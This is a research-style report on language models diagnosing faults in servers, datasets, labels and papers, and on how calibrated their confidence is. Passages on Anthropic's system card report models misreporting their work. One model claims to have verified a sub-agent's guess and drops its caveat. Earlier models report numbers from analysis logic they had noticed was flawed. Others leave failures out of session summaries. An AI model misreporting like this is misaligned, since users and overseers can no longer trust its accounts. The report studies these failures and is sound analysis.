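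Faults also coincide without sabotage. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, Anthropic reports that three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded the answers of its model Claude between August and early September 2025. Anthropic also says that it runs Claude on chips from three makers and sells access through several cloud providers. A bad answer that a user complained about could therefore have come from one of the bugs, several or none.

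### A lost cache that looks like a surge in demand

In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at the QCon London conference in March 2026, Alex Palcuie, whose job at Anthropic is to keep Claude running, described a recurring misdiagnosis involving the servers that run Claude. To write each new token, the model needs intermediate results, called keys and values, for every earlier token of the conversation. These don't change, so the servers cache them, and the model only has to process the newest token at each step. If the servers lose the cache, they have to reprocess many whole prompts, and they don't have the spare computing power to do it.

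On Palcuie's graphs, the number of requests roughly doubles when the errors appear, and the two later fall together. Whenever he asked Claude what had happened, Claude's answer was that request volume had increased, that this was a capacity problem, and that he needed more servers. He had corrected it six or seven times. The extra requests were caused by a broken cache. Adding servers might even have reduced the errors by absorbing the repeated work, which would have made the diagnosis look correct while the cache stayed broken.

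Palcuie could add the lesson to Claude's file of standing instructions, and Claude would then get this case right, but he expected it to keep confusing correlation with causation in "the other 99 situations". He recognised the pattern because he had seen the same outage many times in the past year, whereas a new colleague would have believed the diagnosis. This is one engineer's recollection, and he gave no count of how often Claude's diagnoses were right. But he works for the company that makes the model, so he has little reason to exaggerate its failings.

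The answer was also the same every time. Agreement among repeated samples would therefore have given this wrong diagnosis a confidence close to 1.

In the same talk, Palcuie describes a case in which Claude did much better. On New Year's Eve, he asked it about a rise in server errors. Claude traced them to a bug in the image-processing code that was triggered only by requests with exactly 22 images. That explained every error, and Palcuie says he would have stopped there and passed the bug to another team. Claude then looked up who was sending the requests. About 200 accounts had all started that night, and they belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 registered with the same email template. Claude concluded that this was fraud. The bug was real, but Claude had also looked for evidence that would distinguish ordinary customers who ran into a bug from an organised group of fake accounts.

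### When a good fit is not evidence

Both of Claude's diagnoses fitted the observations they started from. A good fit is a reason for confidence only if the observations would be unlikely if the explanation were false. The cache example doesn't meet this condition, because either a surge in demand or a lost cache would make requests and errors rise together.

Bayes' theorem shows what follows. Let *h₁* to *hₘ* be all the possible causes, of which exactly one is true, and let *E* be the observations. The probability of the first cause is then

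$$P(h_1\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid h_1)\,P(h_1)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}P(E\mid h_j)\,P(h_j)}$$

The term *P(E | h₁)* measures how well the cause *h₁* fits the observations. If every possible cause fits them equally well, even perfectly, this term cancels out and the probability of *h₁* stays at *P(h₁)*, its value before anyone looked at the graph.

Suppose that surges cause 30% of a company's outages and lost caches cause the other 70%, and that both always produce the graph Palcuie described. The probability of a surge is still 30% after an engineer has seen the graph. A model that always answers "surge" without hedging would be overconfident by 70 percentage points. Now the engineer counts the new prompts that users have sent, leaving out automatic repeats, and finds no increase. If that happens in 90% of lost caches but only 5% of surges, the probability of a surge falls to

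$$\frac{0.30\times0.05}{0.30\times0.05+0.70\times0.90}\approx0.02$$

One number that the two causes predict differently has done more than the whole graph.

The calculation also assumes that the list of causes is complete. A burst of automatic retries, like the one in the *SREGym* failure described earlier, can make requests and errors rise together too. If the list omits it, its share of the probability goes to the listed causes, which all look more likely than they are.

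*PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an incident at Microsoft in which machines became unreachable when engineers tried to upgrade their operating system. Test machines started up healthy but failed after a reboot. Given a written report of the incident, a model blamed a conflict between the upgrade and outdated firmware (the built-in software that starts a computer). The actual cause was an error in how the operating system sorts processors into groups, which could disrupt the boot process. The firmware explanation fit all the reported details, and an engineer could not tell at a glance that it was wrong.

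Collecting more of the same data does not always reveal how strongly one component affected another. *Root Cause Analysis with Latent Confounders using Partial Ancestral Graphs* (2026) deals with failures in which an unmeasured variable affects several measured ones. When this makes the strength of an effect impossible to determine from the data, the method calculates bounds on it instead of a single value.

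An engineer can often distinguish between possible causes by changing something. Palcuie's team gives Claude a list of recent changes to the company's systems, and Claude tends to announce that it has found the root cause when it has found, in his words, "three possible issues". If one of the changes is easy to undo, the team undoes it and checks whether the errors go down. Being able to test causes this way may be one reason why Anthropic gives a more favourable account of Claude's work on failures in its automated building and testing of software. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes how about 44 tests on a new service were not running, and Claude found that they had disappeared when a new setting was switched on that morning. The timing alone is weak evidence that the setting was the cause, but someone can switch it off again and see whether the tests return.

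### Possible routes and wrong causes

Riddell and colleagues tested how well models reason about such failures after ordinary software has picked out the unusual logs, metrics and traces. They used 152 faults from MicroSS and 148 from Online Boutique, a demonstration web shop. The models could also consult a map of how the system's parts depend on each other. Each model had to name the three most likely causes in order and give, for each, the faulty component, the type of fault and the route by which the fault had spread.

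All six models were open models that a company could run on its own machines, ranging from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to Command R+ with 104 billion. Each model worked in up to three ways: answering in a single pass, alternating between reasoning and looking things up, or making a plan and then carrying it out. There were 48,000 runs in total, including tests in which the researchers withheld some of the data.

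Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters named the correct component and fault type most often. For each system, the table gives its results with whichever way of working scored better.

| | MicroSS | Online Boutique |
|---|---|---|
| Correct cause ranked first | 31% | 3.5% |
| Correct cause among the three | 36% | 8.8% |
| Random guessing, ranked first | 2% | 0.1% |
| Random guessing, among the three | 6% | 0.4% |

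Qwen was not asked for probabilities, but its ranking of three possible causes gives a rough idea of its confidence. When the correct cause was among the three, Qwen ranked it first about 86% of the time on MicroSS (31 out of 36). On Online Boutique, the harder system, it did so only about 40% of the time, little better than the 33% expected from a random order.

An explanation can describe a possible route for a fault to spread and still misidentify the cause. When Llama 3.3 looked things up as it reasoned about Online Boutique, in 54% of runs its first hypothesis included a route that exists in the system. The component and fault type were both correct in 0.3% of runs. An engineer who checked only whether the fault could have spread as described would have accepted more than half of these explanations.

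To find out what went wrong, Riddell and colleagues listed 16 types of reasoning failure. Seven are general, such as citing an alert that does not exist or getting the order of events wrong. Four are specific to root cause analysis, such as blaming the component that reported a symptom. The other five concern how the model conducts the investigation or handles numbers, such as repeating a step without making progress. GPT-5 then checked 3,073 of the runs for these failures and found an average of 4.6 to 5.1 per run, depending on how the model worked. Two of the researchers checked 30 of GPT-5's assessments and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.92.

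Four reasoning failures were most clearly associated with wrong answers: settling on one hypothesis too early, repeating steps without making progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a belief that later evidence contradicts. When one of these was present, the share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower. These failures may not have caused the errors, since a hard case can lead to both a stalled investigation and a wrong answer. They could still serve as warning signs, and an engineer can look for them without relying on the model's assessment of its own work.

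Accuracy often rose when the researchers withheld the traces, by up to about 7 percentage points for the complete diagnosis. The traces were noisy and numerous, and the models focused on which program had called which and neglected other connections, such as two programs sharing a machine.

These results provide little evidence about the strongest current models, which are far more capable than any of the six. The setting was also easier than real operations in one important way, because every case had exactly one fault.

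### What the benchmarks score

The Online Boutique failures come from OpenRCA, a 2025 benchmark with 335 failures and 68 gigabytes of logs, metrics and traces. At its launch, the best model solved about 11% of them even with a specialised agent, according to *Beyond Microservices* (2026). Scores have probably risen since then, but *DataTrace* (November 2026) still reports that strong models solve well under half.

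An OpenRCA answer can name one or two causes, each with a component, a reason and a starting time. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) examined runs of the benchmark's own agent and found that the agent often left some files unopened and tended to choose the first anomaly it saw. An answer reached this way may sound as certain as one based on a complete search.

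Newer benchmarks also assess how the model reached its answer. OpenRCA 2.0 adds the causal steps between the fault and its symptoms, and *DataTrace* reports that the evidence did not support a large share of the correct answers. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) lets the agent investigate a stored copy of a failure and checks which evidence it collected. These checks matter for calibration because a lucky guess counts as a correct diagnosis if only the final answer is scored. A model that guesses well on familiar failures could look well calibrated and then be just as confident about an unfamiliar one.

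An answer can score highly even when it names the wrong cause. In an example from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), which uses written incident reports, file uploads failed because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers. The model correctly said that uploads were affected but blamed a problem in a "backend service, API, or database". Its answer still scored highly because the scoring counted the words it shared with the official report. Many reports have the form "A due to B", where A is the consequence and B the cause, so an answer can earn much of the credit by getting A right.

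None of these benchmarks appears to collect and score a probability that each diagnosis is correct. The best agent at OpenRCA's launch was right 11% of the time, so if each unhedged answer counts as fully confident, it was overconfident by about 89 percentage points. It is unknown whether the agent was more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.

### Estimating confidence from past incidents

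The most direct measurement of calibration for root causes dates from 2023, when Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to estimate whether a proposed cause was correct. Their four-step method, PACE-LM, needs only the incident description and the text of the diagnosis, so it can assess the output of any model.

The system first searches an archive of 98,308 past incidents and retrieves about 15 whose descriptions are most similar to the new one, along with their recorded causes. GPT-4 then writes several short analyses of whether these incidents provide enough evidence to judge the new case, and answers yes or no several times after each analysis. The evidence score is the share of yes answers.

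Next, GPT-4 writes analyses of whether the proposed cause is accurate, supported by the past incidents, and detailed enough to help an engineer. It then gives a series of grades, and their average is the cause score. The researchers chose the mapping from the two scores to a confidence by minimizing ECE on 2,000 incidents with known outcomes, and tested it on 3,000 others.

GPT-4 had itself proposed one of the sets of causes it assessed, and 43.4% of the causes in that set were correct. The table gives the ECE for that set with and without the evidence score and the fitted mapping.

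| | Without fitted mapping | With fitted mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Cause score only | 0.261 | 0.157 |
| Cause score and evidence score | 0.118 | 0.082 |

The full method's ECE is 31% of the 0.261 in the first cell. The published version, *LM-PACE* (2024), also gives 31% of the error from direct prompting, on a dataset of over 100,000 Microsoft incidents, most of which belonged to the archive. For causes proposed by older and weaker models, the ECE fell further, to between 15% and 26% of its starting value.

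Asking whether there was enough information to judge (the evidence score) improved calibration more than correcting the grades afterwards (the mapping). By itself, the mapping reduced the error from 0.261 to 0.157, while the evidence score reduced it to 0.118. The order was the same for all five sets of proposed causes.

The low ECE does not show how well the confidences separate correct causes from wrong ones, and the paper reports no AUROC. However, human reviewers rated 86% of the causes given a confidence of 80% or more as clearly or very similar to the true cause. That is about twice the overall share of correct causes, so the high confidences were informative. The comparison is rough because the overall share is based on GPT-4's labels rather than human ratings. GPT-4 also estimated the probability that each cause was correct, so if it made the same mistakes in both roles, the calibration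 would look better than it was.

It is less clear how much retrieving past incidents helped, because all four versions in the table did it. Zhang and colleagues argue that the method could not work without retrieval, since the model would have to rely on general knowledge and superficial similarities, but they give no ECE for a version without it. They found that when the evidence score was low, GPT-4 tended to rate wrong causes too high and correct ones too low, which suggests that relevant past incidents improved its judgement.

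Retrieval should help most with faults that recur. In one case that received high confidence, physical machines of a certain type sometimes stopped responding after a reboot or a bad update, and the proposed cause matched the recorded one almost word for word. New faults are harder because the search looks for similar descriptions, so it can return incidents with the same symptoms but a different cause. For example, if a lost cache caused the failure but the archive was full of genuine surges in demand, the retrieved incidents would support the wrong diagnosis.

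The method also depends on an accurate archive. Palcuie's team now has Claude draft its reports on past incidents, and he finds that these drafts settle on a single cause too quickly and leave out history that only the staff know. The team therefore tells Claude to insert a note for a human wherever it is uncertain, and does not treat a report as official until someone has resolved every note. Without that check, a confident misdiagnosis could enter the archive and be used as evidence in later diagnoses.

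## Noticing, diagnosing and reporting problems in data

Flawed data seldom produces an error or an alert, as a failing program or service usually does. If a weather station's file contains a zero for every hour in which the thermometer was broken, a program will average the zeros with the real readings. A language model that analyses this file may not notice the zeros, may misdiagnose them as, for instance, a run of freezing nights, or may recognise them as broken readings and report the average anyway. The user gets the same wrong average in the same tone each time, but the remedies differ. A more thorough search for faults would help a model that overlooked the zeros, but not one that had already recognised them.

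### Faults that raise no error

*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a typical silent fault. A system of agents had to average an index of geomagnetic activity from three files, each with 8,760 hourly measurements and no header row. The usual Python function for reading such files treats the first row as column names by default, so a row of measurements became the headings. When the program joined the tables, the number of rows grew 260-fold without an error message. A simple rule that needed no language model caught the fault on a sample of 100 rows. It raised an alarm whenever a join multiplied the number of rows by more than five, whatever the cause.

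Other faults leave the size of the data unchanged. *AgentCheck* (2026) gave five agents prepared replies from their tools, some of them faulty. Every agent did worst on replies that were stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty, none of which come with an error code. The best agent overall handled 29 of 40 such cases correctly, and the weakest handled 13. In one case, the question was about India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure as if it were current. Three agents repeated the old figure, while the other two read the year in the reply and gave the latest figure. Greater reasoning ability may not prevent such errors. *SARC-DQ* (2026) cites AgentNoiseBench, a benchmark in which strong reasoning models made confident errors when their tools returned corrupted results.

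*RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such faults reduce models' accuracy. Experts collected 53 questions about clean tables from fields such as health and education, then wrote programs that insert one type of fault at a time, in at most 10% of the rows. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the nine models when they could run code.

| Type of fault | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini |
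|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 85 | 100 |
| Missing values | 38 | 74 | 51 |
| Bad values, such as −1 or "TEST" | 42 | 55 | 55 |
| Outliers, such as a resting heart rate of 220 | 60 | 65 | 83 |
| Inconsistent units or formats | 74 | 74 | 79 |
| Contradictions, such as a ride that ends before it starts | 30 | 45 | 41 |

The models were instructed to watch for all five types of fault, so a general warning was not enough. If each answer counts as fully confident, o4-mini was not overconfident on clean tables but was overconfident by 59 percentage points on contradictory ones. Its accuracy dropped by about 38 points on average across all five types. The introduction to *RADAR* gives 59 points as the drop on flawed tables in general, but that figure applies only to contradictory tables, the hardest type. The models date from the first half of 2025, so current ones may do much better.

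The faults in *RADAR* are artificial, whereas *DCA-Bench* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses 221 real problems that people had reported on eight platforms for sharing datasets. For example, one dataset's documentation listed 194 stories, but the file contained 190. The best agent found about 30% of the problems without help and 78% when a hint described the problem, named the files and gave part of the context. The agent could therefore recognise many of the problems it had missed, although such a hint also gives away part of the diagnosis. The agents ran on models from 2024 and early 2025.

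*DCA-Bench* counts an answer as a success if it identifies the known problem and gives at least one correct piece of evidence. The score doesn't measure false alarms, so an agent that listed fifty suspicions could score well and still be as tiring to deal with as the early bug reports to curl.

### The wrong repair

After noticing a faulty value, a model must still decide how to repair it. In some of the *RADAR* tasks, the model could work out the value from other columns, such as a missing body mass index from height and weight. In others, it had to drop the row. With access to code, o4-mini answered 68% of the tasks correctly when the right repair was to drop rows, but only 45% when it had to derive or replace values. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 67% and 31%. Gu and colleagues observed that running code lets models apply a generic routine, such as deleting every incomplete row, without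 identifying the exact fault. A model that deletes these rows is assuming, without saying so, that the missing values can't be recovered, and it reaches the right answer whenever that happens to be true.

A diagnosis can also concern where a dataset came from. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes such a case within the company. A researcher asked Opus 4.8 whether it was sure that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written a dataset of conversations. It replied that it was not, and accurately explained that its only source was one line in the dataset's documentation.

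The researcher then told Opus 4.8 to investigate a particular run. It passed the job to a sub-agent, a separate copy of the model that does one part of a task and reports back. The sub-agent could not tell from the run's identifier which model had generated the conversations, so it guessed Opus 4.7 and added a caveat. Opus 4.8 checked some side facts, such as the meaning of a code name, but not whether the sub-agent had actually traced the run. It then told the researcher that Opus 4.7 had generated the conversations and that "I verified this myself". The researcher eventually asked the colleague who had made the dataset and learned that the model was Haiku 4.5, which matched the documentation.

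The sub-agent labelled its wrong guess as a guess, but the message to the researcher left out that doubt. Scoring only the sub-agent's claim would miss the lost caveat. Anyone measuring the calibration of a multi-agent system therefore has to score the message that the user receives, since each step can drop a caveat from the one before. The case is not evidence of how often this happens, because Anthropic chose it as an example of the model's shortcomings from problems that people had flagged in about 5,600 sessions.

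### Seeing the fault and giving the number anyway

The same document describes a test of whether Claude models report results that they have reason to distrust. The model either receives or writes a small program that analyses some data. A few data points are flawed, and a supplied program handles them badly, for example by silently setting broken measurements to 0 instead of leaving them out. To pass, the model must notice and correct the problem before reporting the summary figure the user wants.

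The harm is easy to calculate. Suppose that eight working sensors read 47, 48, 49, 50, 50, 51, 52 and 53 degrees, and that two others are broken. The eight readings add up to 400, so their mean is 50. With two zeros added, the mean is 400 / 10, or 40. In general, if a share *f* of the measurements becomes zero and the rest have the mean *μ*, the reported mean is

$$(1-f)\,\mu$$

The error can also create a difference where there is none. If two machines both run at 50 degrees, but 2% of one's readings and 12% of the other's are broken and recorded as 0, the reported means are 49 and 44. An engineer might then try to find out why the second machine runs cooler.

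Leaving out the broken readings is better but not always right. If the two sensors failed because they overheated, at 60 and 62 degrees, the true mean of all ten was 52.2, not 50. How to report the mean therefore depends on why the sensors failed. If nobody knows, whoever writes the report should say so.

In Anthropic's test, earlier models mostly failed by noticing that the program's logic was questionable but reporting its numbers anyway. Claude Opus 4.5 was especially prone to this. Opus 4.8 was the first to get a perfect score, meaning it never reported false numbers.

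Measuring how well a model judges its own work would not reveal these failures. A model that has called the logic questionable already has grounds for low confidence in the result, and its fault is leaving this out of its message. Anthropic similarly says that early versions of Claude did not notice such problems, but that recent ones increasingly notice them and still don't mention them. It regards this as a failure of alignment rather than ability.

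The developer ran the test itself and cautions that this test and the related ones are relatively simple "toy" evaluations. They are also short, so they predict the behaviour less well in long sessions, where it is most likely to occur. Even a model that passes all of *n* independent cases could have a true failure rate as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), or 3% for 100 cases.

In another of Anthropic's tests, models had to summarise a coding session from its record. Something had gone wrong in the session, such as a failed test or a missing feature. Opus 4.8 left out the important problem in 3.7% of cases, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Anthropic calls this a five-fold reduction, but by its own figures it is more than seven-fold. Opus 4.8 also had perfect or nearly perfect scores on tests with misleading code and unfamiliar tools.

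### How often a flagged label is really wrong

Many datasets label every item, for example with the category of a document or the correct answer to a question. A claim that a label is wrong is a diagnosis, and experts can check each such claim to measure precision, the share of flagged labels that are wrong.

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used four models, now several generations old, to look for wrong labels in datasets. The datasets contain pairs of texts, with a yes-or-no label for whether the second text is consistent with the first. The researchers gave each model four differently worded prompts and averaged the resulting probabilities for each label. Two of the researchers then rechecked the pairs where the models' answer differed from the label, without seeing the answer or the label. From their figures, there were about 180 such pairs among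 640, and the label was wrong in about 46% of them, rising to over two thirds when the models' confidence was above 95%.

A confidence of 95% and a precision of two thirds may look like severe overconfidence, but a well-calibrated model would show a gap as well. The experts looked only at disagreements, and this leaves out all the cases in which the model and the label were both right. Let *c* be the probability that the model's answer is right and *e* the share of wrong labels. If the labels are yes or no and the two kinds of error are independent, then

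$$P(\text{label wrong}\mid\text{disagreement})=\frac{c\,e}{c\,e+(1-c)(1-e)}$$

If a model is right 95% of the time and 10% of a dataset's labels are wrong, 68% of the model's flags would be right (0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045)). If only 1% of the labels were wrong, 16% of its flags would be right.

About 13% of the labels in Nahum and colleagues' sample were wrong. At that rate, the formula gives an accuracy of about 93% for a precision of two thirds, so the models may have been overconfident by only a few points. This is a rough estimate because the errors may not be independent. Pairs that are hard for a model may also have been hard for the person who labelled them.

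Newer tests do not seem to give precision at each level of a current model's confidence. *Adjudicator* (2025) reports only overall results for 1,000 items, exactly half of which had wrong labels. A single language model found 38% of the errors with a precision of 66%, which means it also flagged about 20% of the correct labels. This is a modest result, since flagging items at random would have given a precision of 50%. Precision would be lower in practice. At the same rates, in a dataset of 1,000 items with 100 wrong labels, the model would find 38 of them and raise about 176 false alarms, for a precision of 18%.

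A group of agents did somewhat better, finding 45% of the errors with a precision of 0.85. When they could also consult a knowledge graph, which records how the categories relate, they found 98% of the errors with a precision of 1.00. In this version, a rule based on the graph can override the agents, so most of the improvement came from knowledge about this particular set of categories.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for errors in benchmarks without using models' confidence. Item response theory comes from educational testing and uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how able each test-taker is and how each question behaves. If able test-takers miss a question that weak ones get right, the answer key may be wrong. The study applied this to 114 models' answers on seven benchmarks. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or had no clear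 answer, compared with 3% of the others. Precision was 95% among the 200 most suspicious items. Some errors came from mechanical labelling rules, and others had carried over from older datasets.

### Errors that a model learns along with the task

All these methods look for labels that conflict with the predictions of one or more models, so they miss labelling errors that the models have learned.

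Suppose 100 of 1,000 office memos are wrongly labelled "letter". If someone mislabelled them at random, a model trained on all 1,000 learns to predict "memo" with about 90% confidence. Each wrong label contradicts that prediction, so a detector can flag it. If the 100 are instead exactly the memos printed on letterhead, the model learns that a letterhead means "letter" and predicts that label with nearly full confidence. The error rate is still 10%, but the detector finds none of the errors because the wrong labels match the model's predictions.

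*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) found labeling errors in a widely used benchmark for sorting scanned documents. The benchmark contains 400,000 pages in 16 categories, most of them from the files of American tobacco companies, and its makers never published definitions of the categories. Seven volunteer students inspected every page over about two years, using criteria the researchers wrote, and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters. Of the pages labeled as letters that received a new label, 84% were relabeled as memos.

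The researchers then tested confident learning, a standard detection method that compares the labels with the predictions of a model trained on them. They used eleven classifiers, none of them generative language models. The human review had found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of the test pages, but the method's estimates ranged from 2.0% to 6.0%. Between 40% and 57% of the labels it flagged were wrong, and it found only 11% to 23% of all the wrong labels. The most accurate classifier found the fewest wrong labels, probably because a model that reproduces the labels more closely also reproduces more of their errors.

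Some pages contain only a notice that the image is not available online. They belong to none of the 16 categories, but most are labeled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and all 45 predicted "advertisement" for all 54 such pages in the test set, including the 11 with a different label. Their agreement was not evidence that the pages were advertisements, because they had all learned from the same labeling mistake.

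A general language model that was not trained on the benchmark has not learned its errors in this way and should be a more independent check. But a popular dataset may well have been in its training data, and Nahum and colleagues point out that the model would then tend to repeat the wrong labels. The model also needs the researchers' criteria for distinguishing letters from memos. Without them, it would have to rely on its own distinction, and its confidence would refer to that distinction.

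### When the answer key is wrong

Wrong labels distort calibration scores, just as a judge's grading errors do. For example, a perfectly calibrated model might give 95% confidence to each of 100 answers and get 95 right. If the answer key is wrong for four of those 95, the model scores 91 and appears overconfident by four percentage points. Its Brier score rises from 0.0475 to 0.0835 because those four correct answers are counted as confident mistakes.

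In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (September 2026), Meyer, Rossi and colleagues found errors of about this size. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA benchmark and had each model state its confidence in each answer. They then checked by hand every answer that the automatic scoring had marked wrong.

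Some of these answers were right. One model had answered "Mickey Dolenz (The Monkees)" where the key had "Dolenz, The Monkees". The key also listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model had correctly answered eight. The corrections raised the number of right answers from 86 to 90 for DeepSeek and from 88 to 91 for Sonnet. The researchers also removed a disputed question about the origin of French fries, on which both models had been marked wrong. About a third of each model's apparent mistakes were errors or disputes in the scoring (5 of 14 for DeepSeek and 4 of 12 for Sonnet). This share will tend to grow as models improve, since they make fewer real mistakes while the key stays the same.

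After the corrections, stated confidence looked good, with an ECE of 0.03 for DeepSeek and 0.05 for Sonnet, and AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94. Agreement with three further samples did worse, with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79. Müller and colleagues found that agreement was the only well-calibrated method, but they tested longer answers and other models. In this study, the models often repeated their errors. All three further samples agreed with the original answer in four of DeepSeek's nine real mistakes and two of Sonnet's eight. All these figures are imprecise because there were so few mistakes. Rewording the request for confidence without changing its meaning also moved between 4% and 9% of the scores for the same answers across a threshold of 0.8.

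The study also shows that a language model can make mistakes when it supplies the answer key. DeepSeek wrote 100 short claims about the lives of 20 people and gave its confidence in each. Sonnet compared the claims with Wikipedia and marked 20 as contradicted by the article. When the researchers checked these 20 by hand, they confirmed only five. The article supported the other 15 or did not settle them, so without this check they would have been wrongly counted as DeepSeek's errors.

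In both parts of the study, the researchers rechecked only what the scoring had marked as wrong. Such an audit can raise a model's measured accuracy but never lower it, because it misses every case in which the model gives the same wrong answer as the answer key. Those missed cases can matter more than the errors the audit finds. The best published classifier for RVL-CDIP agrees with 98.8% of the 40,000 test labels, so it disagrees with only about 480. Larson and Leach counted 4,317 errors among those labels, so the classifier must repeat at least 3,800 of them. By their criteria, it is right on at most about 90% of the pages. If its confidence averaged 98.8%, it would look perfectly calibrated against the test labels but would be overconfident by at least eight percentage points.

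A fairer audit also includes answers that the scoring marked as right. Experts can check a sample instead of every answer. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) sorts a model's answers by stated confidence and has people verify some from each group. The confidences were miscalibrated but good enough for this sorting, and the method estimated the model's overall accuracy with little bias. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) instead has experts check the labels whose correction would change the final score the most. In its experiments, this usually reached the desired precision with fewer checks than comparable methods.

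Both methods assume the expert's verdict is correct, which is mostly reasonable for trivia questions. But on a sample of 1,500 pages from RVL-CDIP, the annotators' agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even with written criteria for every category.

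## Confidence about faults in methods and analyses

An analysis has a methodological fault if its conclusion doesn't follow from its data. This can happen even when the code runs and the data are correct, so someone has to notice that the method could not support the conclusion.

One such fault is test data leaking into training. Suppose a hospital trains a program to recognise a disease in scans, then tests it on other scans. If some test scans come from patients whose earlier scans were in the training set, the program may recognise the patient instead of the disease. Say these scans make up 30% of the test, and the program gets all of them right and 70% of the rest. Its reported accuracy is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 79%, but it will be right for only 70% of new patients.

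Another fault is a misspecified statistical model, one whose assumptions don't fit the data. The Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counts, assumes that the variance equals the mean. Suppose an analyst uses it for daily accident counts from 100 independent days, with a mean of 4 and a variance of 12. The model gives the average a standard error of √(4/100) = 0.20, but the correct value is √(12/100) = 0.35. The analyst's 95% confidence intervals would contain the true average only about 74% of the time.

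### Real errors in published papers

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find errors in real papers. Its benchmark, SPOT, contains 83 papers with 91 errors, and the papers' own authors had acknowledged every error in a correction, a retraction or a reply to a critic. Most are faulty equations or proofs (37), duplicated images (27) or numbers that disagree between text, tables and figures (18). Only six concern statistics or experimental design, so SPOT is a better test of finding errors in general than of finding faults in methods.

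Each model received a whole paper and had to list only errors that undermine its scientific validity. The papers averaged about 13,000 tokens and 18 images. OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 21.1% of the known errors, and 6.1% of the errors it reported were known ones. If each reported error counts as a fully confident claim, and only known errors count as correct, o3 was overconfident by about 94 percentage points.

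That figure is probably too high, because SPOT counts every report that doesn't match a known error as a false alarm. One of the papers disputes that human emissions have much effect on the climate. It calculates the warming effect of carbon dioxide from the formula

$$\Delta F=5.35\,\ln\frac{C}{C_0}$$

but uses the base-10 logarithm instead of the natural one. For a doubling of the concentration, this gives 1.6 watts per square metre instead of 3.7. o3 found the mistake and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. o3 also objected that the paper confuses how long one molecule of carbon dioxide stays in the air with how long a raised concentration lasts. Climate scientists have often made this objection to similar arguments, but it isn't the error that the author acknowledged, so SPOT's rules make it a false alarm.

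Experts who read the models' reports on a few papers in detail, though, mostly found the reports wrong. Son and colleagues consulted the papers' authors when an expert was unsure, and they credit the models with finding only one genuine error that nobody had recorded, a surface area given in square centimetres that should have been in square metres.

o3's tone revealed little about whether its diagnoses of a withdrawn mathematics paper were correct. The software that converted the paper to text had dropped some symbols from an integral. o3 mistook this damage for the authors' error and declared that it invalidated Theorem 2.3. The theorem's real flaw was that it needed an assumption the authors had made without noticing. After the researchers repaired the text, o3 reported that the paper contained no errors.

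### What SPOT's confidence figure measures

Son and colleagues report that the models' confidence clustered near zero and was only weakly related to their success. This seems to contradict the overconfidence in their reports. But the researchers did not ask the models how confident they were. They ran each model eight times on each paper and counted the number of runs, *c*, that found a given known error. From this they estimated the probability that at least one of *K* runs would find it:

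$$\hat{p}=1-\binom{8-c}{K}\Big/\binom{8}{K}$$

With *K* = 1, this is the share of runs that found the error. With *K* = 4, an error found in one of the eight runs scores 0.5, because half of the possible sets of four runs include that run.

The SPOT figure differs from the agreement among samples described earlier, which measures how often a model repeats its own answer, right or wrong. The SPOT figure covers only the known errors, so a false alarm that a model raised in all eight runs would not affect it, and nobody could calculate it for a new paper whose errors are still unknown. Values near zero therefore show that the models rarely found the errors, not that they doubted what they reported.

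The weak relation between confidence and success is also hard to interpret, because whether *K* is 4 or 1, the comparison doesn't test whether a model is more confident when it is right. Son and colleagues measure success as the share of known errors that a model finds in at least one of four runs. With *K* = 4, the average of their confidence figure estimates this same share, so they would be comparing a number with itself. With *K* = 1, the average is the success rate of a single run, which can't be higher than the success rate over four runs.

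### Nearly certain about radiology reports

In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether the conclusion of a radiologist's report on a cancer scan followed from the findings, and to give their confidence. The researchers made 8,500 faulty versions of 3,000 reports from Oxford hospitals by altering the conclusion, for example by swapping "left" and "right" or replacing "mild" with "severe".

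Three open-weight models, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, gave a verdict and a confidence from 1 to 5. Their instructions were to use 1 or 2 when the evidence was ambiguous, but no model gave a confidence below 3, and over 99% of the confidences were 4 or 5. With the same instructions, Llama flagged 39% of the unaltered reports as faulty. Verdicts with higher confidence were generally more accurate, but the models used too little of the scale for their confidence to be of much use.

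The models also mostly assigned probabilities close to 0 or 1 to the words "true" and "false". Their ECE was 0.09 for Qwen, 0.14 for Llama and 0.19 for Gemma. Warr and colleagues trained small networks on about 25,000 reports from the same hospitals. The networks with at least six layers gave similarly extreme probabilities, but their ECE was about 0.03 because their verdicts were more often right.

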